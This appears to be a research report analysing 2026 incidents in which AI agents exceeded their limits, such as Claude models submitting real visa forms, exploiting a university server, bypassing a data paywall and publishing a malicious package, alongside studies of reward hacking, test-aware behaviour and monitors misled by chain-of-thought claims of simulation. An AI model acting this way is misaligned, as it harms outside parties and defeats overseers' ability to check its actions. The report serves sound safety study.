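The applications added to the department's records, but nobody has reported a change to an existing record. The official said the department had processed none of the applications and that the model had compromised no systems. The model was very unlikely to get a visa this way, since applicants normally also pay a fee and attend an interview. Processing the forms might still have wasted officials' time.

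Anthropic told the State Department about the applications on 8 October, the same day it met the Philadelphia police. That was more than four months after the first application and five to ten weeks after the other 19. It is not clear when Anthropic found them, so the delay could be due to slow detection, slow reporting or both.

The 19 applications sent in August are harder to excuse than the one in May, because by then Anthropic knew that a test could reach outsiders by mistake. On 30 July it had announced that its models had hacked into real companies during tests.

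The incident had political consequences out of proportion to the harm. According to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), it led to the first "action" by the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had created on 4 October. The task force told AI companies that they must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models, but named no penalties for failing to do so.

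### Whether the visa forms had anything to do with a score

Developers use practice environments for both training and evaluation, and they usually score the results. This task was quite possibly scored too, which might explain why the model looked for the real form, since a page that fails to load is unlikely to earn points.

This explanation fits the form submission less well. If the task was to stop before submitting, then submitting could only lose points. A scoring procedure that checked the practice copy would also have found nothing there, because the answers had gone to the State Department. The model may not have known how the scoring worked, but it is at least as likely that it overlooked the instruction to stop or treated the real website as another copy.

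The visa forms put unwanted entries into a government system, so they fit Booth's word "meddled" better than anything OpenAI's agents are known to have done on American government websites. Anthropic also disclosed them in the same report as the homicide tip, which Booth cites. However, it is odd to describe twenty visa forms as government data.

The word "meddling" may not be much of a clue, because the Associated Press seemed to use it for any kind of interference when it wrote in October of agents "meddling with everything from U.S. government websites to healthcare data". OpenAI's agents are still the more likely match, but the visa forms are a serious alternative.

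### Outside servers and paid data

In the remaining cases, Claude either could not complete a task in the permitted way or could complete it more easily in another way. The table gives the aim and known effect of each case, based mainly on Bot Mutiny's account of the report.

| Case | Aim | Known effect | Was a score at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University server | Finish a scientific analysis | Claude copied some of the server's code and ran commands on it | Unclear |
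| Local government's property map | Apparently to get property data | Claude sent requests directly to the server behind the map | Unclear |
| State agency's dashboard | Get figures for a researcher's statistics project | Claude read data without paying the fee | Probably not |
| Limits on Claude's web-reading tool | Reach pages or information that the tool did not allow | None reported | Unclear |

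The university case is the most serious of these. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university-hosted tool it needed, so it exploited flaws in the university's server until it could run commands there. Running commands on a company's server was also an important step in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents then went on to steal credentials and source code, but nobody has reported anything similar at the university.

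The property map and dashboard cases involved a different model, Claude Mythos 5. In the property map case, the model used working credentials it had found on the site. The limits on the web-reading tool were Anthropic's, so evading them mainly broke the company's own rules.

A developer would normally score the scientific analysis if it was a test question, but not if it was real research. In either case Claude had a task to finish, and this alone could explain why it looked for another way to do it.

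### The Georgia voting data

More is known about the dashboard, because it very probably belonged to the state of Georgia. On 25 October, *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) reported a case that closely matches the one in Anthropic's report. In both, Claude was working on an internal statistics project and used a dashboard to get data that normally costs money.

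*Artificial intelligence bot accesses Georgia voting data* (Wickert and Groves, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude took only totals, which anyone could work out from voter data that the state sells. Claude did not obtain individual voters' records, enter the voter registration system or change any voting records.

Georgia officials then disputed that there had been a paywall to bypass. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026) reports that the secretary of state's office said the information was available on its free public Data Hub. This conflicts with Axios's original story, which cited Georgia officials as well as Anthropic for the claim about the paywall.

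Both accounts could be true if the state charges for detailed records but publishes some totals for free. Claude would then have worked around a restriction to get figures it could have downloaded openly. That would reduce the harm to almost nothing, but it would not make the behaviour much better unless Claude knew about the free version.

Anthropic's statements also differ on whether this happened during training. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Claude accessed Georgia state vote count information behind paywall, Axios reports* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as first saying that Claude had accessed the totals "in a training run". The statement in a later version of the story, Reuters' *Anthropic’s Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026), does not include those words. In Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026), the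 spokesperson instead says the model "was being used internally for a statistics project".

The difference matters for Booth's explanation because a model helping a researcher normally has no score to gain, unlike a model in reinforcement learning. The statistics project is the more likely version, since Anthropic also mentioned it in its report of 9 October. If that version is correct, Claude worked around a restriction when it had no test score to maximise, although scores in earlier training could still have encouraged this behaviour.

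Booth's reference to government data could also be to Georgia's voting totals. They are government data, and the story broke eleven days before Booth's article appeared. But Claude only read the totals, so "meddled" would again be a strong word.

### Whether the impact was minimal

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic judged the harm to the outside world minimal and knew of no case that involved customers' data. The known effects support this. The State Department processed none of the applications, the data Claude obtained from Georgia was public or nearly so, and nobody at the police department read the homicide tip before Anthropic reported it.

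Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, however. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it encouraging that the company had disclosed the cases voluntarily, but said the disclosure showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification" of AI systems. METR and Redwood Research provided some verification for the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI limited what they could examine. There is no sign of a similar inquiry into the October cases.

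Anthropic considers these cases less severe than its models' earlier break-ins. That seems right for the visa forms and the Georgia data, but is more debatable for the university server. Before the break-ins, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation. There is no report that it did the same before the scientific analysis, so Claude may have had less excuse for exploiting the server, even if it did less damage.

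### The suspension of live internet access

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It said access would stay off until it had confirmed that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". Europa Press's *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) describes the condition as guaranteeing control of the agents, which is stricter, because a monitor could catch every improper submission while the model kept attempting them.

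The company already had some monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated classifier that watches for a model aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly getting onto the internet. If it detects any of this, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A model that has permission to browse the web and submits an ordinary form does none of these things, so the classifier could easily miss it.

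Anthropic has since built new tools, which blocked all the cases in the report when the company tested them. Blocking those cases is a minimum requirement. It is not strong evidence that the tools would stop other problems, because Anthropic knew about the cases when it built them. The next problem may differ from these cases, as the visa forms differed from a break-in.

The company also moved some public evaluations offline, stopped running others, and began moving its internal agents to central systems with stronger containment. It acknowledged that training models to behave well is not enough on its own, at least in the short term.

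A TechCrunch article, which Сизов (2026) relays in Ukrainian in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, treated the suspension as an admission that Anthropic could not reliably control its agents. It argues that finding the cases in a review of past activity shows how little Anthropic knew about what its models were doing at the time. It also points out that the company's training falls short in web search and computer use, the skills behind its claim that agents will be useful to professionals.

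The suspension applies to evaluations but not to all internal use, so it would not have prevented the Georgia case if Claude was helping a researcher, as Anthropic now says. The company says it has added separate measures to block that kind of action.

There is no clear sign that Anthropic had restored access by 5 December. On that day, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) still described tighter controls on live connections in evaluations. It reported that Anthropic had switched off "some live web capabilities", whereas the suspension announced in October was complete. Anthropic may have restored limited access, or the article may just have described the original decision loosely.

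## What is known about training on scores as the cause

In Booth's explanation, models trained on scores learn to pursue scores, which leads them to cheat and sometimes to harm outsiders. The three incidents are a poor test of this explanation because the models had different training and none of the incidents was set up as an experiment. Other studies have measured how often models cheat, changed what training rewards, or looked inside models for signs that they recognise cheating.

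### How often models cheat

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, published the most useful figures on how often models cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers hacking exercises in which a model has to find a flag within set rules. AISI defined cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that broke a rule or went outside the scope of the task, and it included failed attempts. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

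All five models cheated in some of their 475 runs. The percentages below come from The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and the numbers of runs are calculated from them.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 |

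With 475 runs, chance alone could move each figure by about three percentage points either way. The differences among the OpenAI models may therefore mean nothing, while the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview is probably real. (The margins are wider if many of the runs were attempts at the same exercise.)

AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how much it cheats. It concluded that this behaviour depends on the details of a model's training as well as its ability. That fits Booth's explanation but doesn't show which part of the training is responsible. Five models from two developers are also too few to rule out a link between capability and cheating.

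AISI used an AI model to search the transcripts for cheating, and describes the resulting rates as lower bounds because that model may have missed some cases.

One run looked like the Hugging Face break-in on a small scale. A configuration error had made the exercise impossible, and the model kept trying to cheat. It set off a security alert when it wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

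Models were already cheating on tests a year earlier. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores, yet disavowed such strategies when asked about them. The models in AISI's study, however, called their cheating wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed. AISI thinks they may sometimes have genuinely misunderstood what was allowed.

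How often a model cheats also depends heavily on the test, so a single percentage means little without a description of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol was in the middle of OpenAI's range in AISI's exercises, but METR found that it cheated more than any earlier model on software tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

### Whether the newest models cheat less

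In December 2026 the press reported much lower cheating rates for some newer models. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December. Its reward hacking benchmark gives 20 models ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test's scenarios take place in 11 environments and that each model attempts every variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

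OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had rates of 4.1%, compared with 14.1% for the older Claude Opus 5. The encouraging results came mostly from these two developers. Rates for Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, while xAI's Grok 4.7 had a rate of 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%.

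These scores have large margins of error. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank among the leaders is unclear, although chance is very unlikely to explain its gap with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. Faisal reports that it has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

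The difference between these figures and AISI's is not a reliable measure of progress, because AISI gave older models hacking exercises, Gray Swan gave newer models everyday work, and the two defined cheating differently. The comparison between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is better evidence, since both took the same test.

A low cheating rate may also mean that a model has recognised a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This tentative experiment took a couple of days and used one unusual task, so it does not explain Gray Swan's results, but it is a reason to interpret them cautiously.

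Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that a model can be score-seeking without reward hacking. It might find a way to cheat on a programming task, predict that a grader would probably catch it, and solve the task properly to protect its score. A developer that punishes every cheat it finds could end up with a model like this, which behaves well only when it expects someone to check its work.

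Unclear rules are a simpler explanation for some apparent cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra had to play chess against a strong program as a test of its ability. In all 20 attempts, Astra used a chess engine available on the computer and didn't mention this in its final answer. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out outside help. In all five attempts with the definition, Astra didn't use the engine and lost.

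Five attempts are few, but the result counts against a simple score-seeking explanation, because a model that cared only about winning would have kept using the engine. Astra may still have been seeking a good score if it took the definition as a hint about the grading. It also did not mention the engine in the first 20 games, which suggests that unclear wording may not fully explain its behavior.

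### Experiments that changed the training

To find out why models cheat, researchers need to change the training and see whether the behaviour changes too. Measuring how often models cheat cannot show the cause.

The July 2026 paper by Højmark, Scheurer and their colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety lab, and OpenAI comes closest to testing the middle of Booth's chain. They found that reinforcement learning meant to improve a model's capabilities also increases score-seeking. To avoid the problem of the agent that ran to the right for a coin, they instilled contrasting beliefs about what earns reward and checked whether the model's behaviour changed to match. A model whose goal is simply to do the task well has little reason to behave differently when only the reward changes.

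This is good evidence that training on scores can create a motive to pursue them. But score-seeking can increase without driving most of what a model does. A model could respond to beliefs about reward in an experiment and still send a false tip to the police through carelessness.

In an Anthropic experiment from November 2025, researchers tested what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training where those cheats were possible. When the model began cheating, it also behaved worse on tests for other misconduct, such as deception and cooperation with attackers, which the training had never rewarded. When it worked on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs.

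The spread of misconduct depended on how the training presented the cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but most of the other misconduct disappeared, so the points alone were not enough to cause it. The model seems to have learned something about what sort of model it was. Goodfire likewise suggests that rewarding cheating may push models towards a "cheater" persona.

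The experiment made cheating unusually easy to learn, because the researchers suggested ways to cheat and chose tasks where those ways worked. It shows that rewarded cheating can cause harm elsewhere, but not how often this happens when developers try to prevent cheating.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment much closer to the Hugging Face case. It simulated a simplified version of that attack, using a hacking exercise that no model could complete honestly. The only way to reach the flag was to follow the main steps of the real attack, ending with private data on an imitation of Hugging Face. Other agents had left notes explaining how to do this. Anthropic kept the technical steps easy so that the result would depend on a model's willingness more than its skill.

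None of eight ordinary Claude models attacked the imitation Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked it in 38% of runs (margin of error roughly 26% to 52%), compared with 0% for the ordinary Claude Opus 4.8.

This is the best available evidence for Booth's causal claim, because it connects rewarded cheating to a break-in of the same general kind. But the ordinary models' results count against the broader claim that training on scores in general is enough to cause such attacks. Those models had also gone through reinforcement learning, with some cheating along the way, and none of them attacked. In this experiment, attacks occurred only after training on tasks chosen to encourage cheating.

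The simulation also cannot show that OpenAI's prototype attacked for the same reason. OpenAI's agents had different training and far more time, and hundreds of them were working together.

### Whether models recognise that they are cheating

A model could learn a rewarded shortcut without recognizing it as a shortcut. In September 2026, Goodfire looked for evidence on this in three open-weight Chinese models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The researchers ran them on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark.

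These rates are far above AISI's, partly because Goodfire counts more things as reward hacking. Its examples include a model reasoning about hidden tests and a model copying a solution word for word from memory when told to solve the problem itself, which can spoil a benchmark but does not harm an outside company. AISI counted only actions that broke a rule or went outside the task.

To find an internal signal of cheating, the researchers gave the model simple, made-up code examples with and without cheating. They averaged the model's internal numbers for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and the model's internal numbers can lie more or less far along it. The researchers then built probes to detect the signal during a run.

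To check whether the direction only reflected some accidental feature of the code examples, the researchers searched ordinary internet text for the passages that produced the strongest signal. One was about computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use. Another described a program that secretly stored information it would need later, so that it could cheat on an image task. Neither looks much like the code examples, so the signal seems to involve the idea of gaming a measure.

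Goodfire reports that the probes caught reward hacking that an AI monitor missed when it read the model's chain of thought. This fits AISI's finding that models often cheated without first writing anything about it. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides when to write out its reasoning, rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

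All this makes it harder to argue that models cheat only because they misunderstand the task. But a model that represents an action as cheating could still take it to finish the job rather than to earn points, and the same signal appears when a model merely reads about cheating. Researchers could learn more by suppressing the signal during a task and checking whether the cheating stops. Goodfire's November method, which penalises such signals in training, is a step toward that test.

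The study also covers only models whose internal numbers outsiders can read. Nobody has published a comparable analysis of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, or of the Claude model that sent the tip.

### The testing errors behind Anthropic's break-ins

Anthropic has a different explanation for the break-ins its models carried out during hacking tests. The break-ins involved four models and seven runs, each about 10 to 34 hours long. The outside company that supplied all the exercises had left internet access open through a configuration error. None of the prompts specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

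| Model | What else went wrong | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The exercise contained credentials that gave access to the real internet | Published malicious software, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated system before recognising a real company and stopping |
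| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | Downloaded user data and deleted a user's account |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The command for abandoning the task did not work | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information |

The Mythos 5 case worried Anthropic most. The model had read that a fictional employee regularly installed a Python package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public site where most Python software comes from. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It spent most of the run getting an account, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside computers installed the package, all apparently belonging to security companies that scan new software. PyPI removed it within an hour.

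In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew part of that defence, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

An incident at AISI shows that the configuration errors cannot be the whole explanation. Researchers there deliberately gave models internet access during a hacking test and did not tell them to avoid using it, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). An agent still took unauthorised action in the real world. AISI said it did not yet know when the agent had realised it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it had thought the situation was fictional.

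### Biased reasoning and recklessness

Anthropic now blames two tendencies. It calls the first biased reasoning, meaning that Claude interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing its task. The second is recklessness, meaning that Claude was willing to continue even when this could cause harm.

The evidence for biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 case is strong. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result the original had received from the systems it was using, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly described only about 1% that way, treated 72% as part of a simulation, and expressed no view on the rest. The model could evidently recognise real systems, but not during a task it had committed itself to.

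To test for recklessness, Anthropic edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. When Anthropic added signs of realism just before the model settled on the PyPI plan, the share of runs in which the model said the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with actions outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only a blunt statement that it had reached a live computer on the public internet kept it from uploading the package by the planned route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

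The model stopped in 90% of runs when the last thing it had read was a reminder to stay within its task, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and also found it in the other two cases it studied closely.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated its access as authorized. Stronger evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of runs in which the model accessed the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading pages or data. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the share to zero.

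Anthropic then built new simulations to see how common such behaviour is. One gave models a faulty hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5.

These percentages are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use, because an AI auditor ran the simulations and actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model also recognised that at least part of the situation was fake. The comparison between models is more informative, although the newer models' lower rates are still high for actions this serious.

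The models may also have been pursuing the score. They never abandoned the exercise for some other goal, and an agent passes by getting the flag. But in the January case, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up as soon as it realised that it had made its target unreachable, and then tried to give up seven more times, which an agent determined to get the flag by any means would not have done.

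Anthropic's test on the internal research model is harder to interpret. The researchers told the model that it could abandon a broken task without penalty if it gave a good reason. In runs that started shortly after the model discovered that its target was gone, it always quit within four turns. That counts against a fixed determination to get the flag, but a score-seeking model would also have reason to quit if there were no penalty. Repeating the test with a small penalty for quitting would help separate the two.

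### Whether recklessness could come from training on scores

Anthropic's explanation and Booth's could both be right, because training on scores could make a model act recklessly later, even when its reasoning doesn't involve a score.

Training on scores could plausibly cause this behaviour, because developers sometimes give a model a task that turns out to be broken. If only success earns points, reinforcement learning will favour trying everything over giving up. Anthropic found similar tasks in its own training, in imitation websites and applications where the intended solution was unavailable. Models working on them invented data, guessed passwords and reset other people's accounts, sometimes on the grounds that the website was only simulated.

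Only about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes contained reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour excused in this way. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2–4% of episodes across several models. More than half of the biased reasoning that Anthropic found in Mythos 5's training was about the scoring. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes, the model decided that the tests would not check whether it had broken a rule, and in another 15.5% it guessed what the answer key said.

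But the behaviour did not become more common during training, though one would expect it to if the scores were strengthening it. The milder forms fell from 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training. In the tasks with imitation websites and applications, reckless behaviour excused as simulated fell from 0.65% to 0.14%. Anthropic concluded that its training did not obviously encourage biased reasoning, and found no single root cause.

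That conclusion depends on what the models wrote. A model might stop writing excuses but keep taking the same actions, and a classifier that looks for excuses would then show an improvement. Anthropic saw a related problem. A monitor that read Mythos 5's chain of thought during the PyPI incident flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to classify the actions as harmless. It flagged about half when the chain of thought was removed.

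The training Mythos 5 did not get may matter as much. Anthropic had developed tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and that rewarded the model only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the second, partly because staff found it more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake.

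A later experiment supports that view. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from the middle of its reinforcement learning and trained it further on a wider range of such tasks. Anthropic scored biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The copy averaged 5.2 before the extra training and 2.8 after it, while the released model averaged 4.1. The scores came from an AI grader in 12 simulated scenarios, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the change.

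The improvement came from reinforcement learning too, so "training on scores" is too broad a description of the cause. The effect depends on which behaviour the score rewards. A model rewarded only for success can learn to push past obstacles, but it can learn restraint if the score also rewards stopping.

Anthropic suspects that reward hacking learned in training is the main reason some of its models try to escape their sandboxes more than others, but it has not confirmed this. The version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to cheat shows that such a cause is possible, but not how much rewarded cheating, the missing restraint training and other factors each contributed to Mythos 5's recklessness. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.
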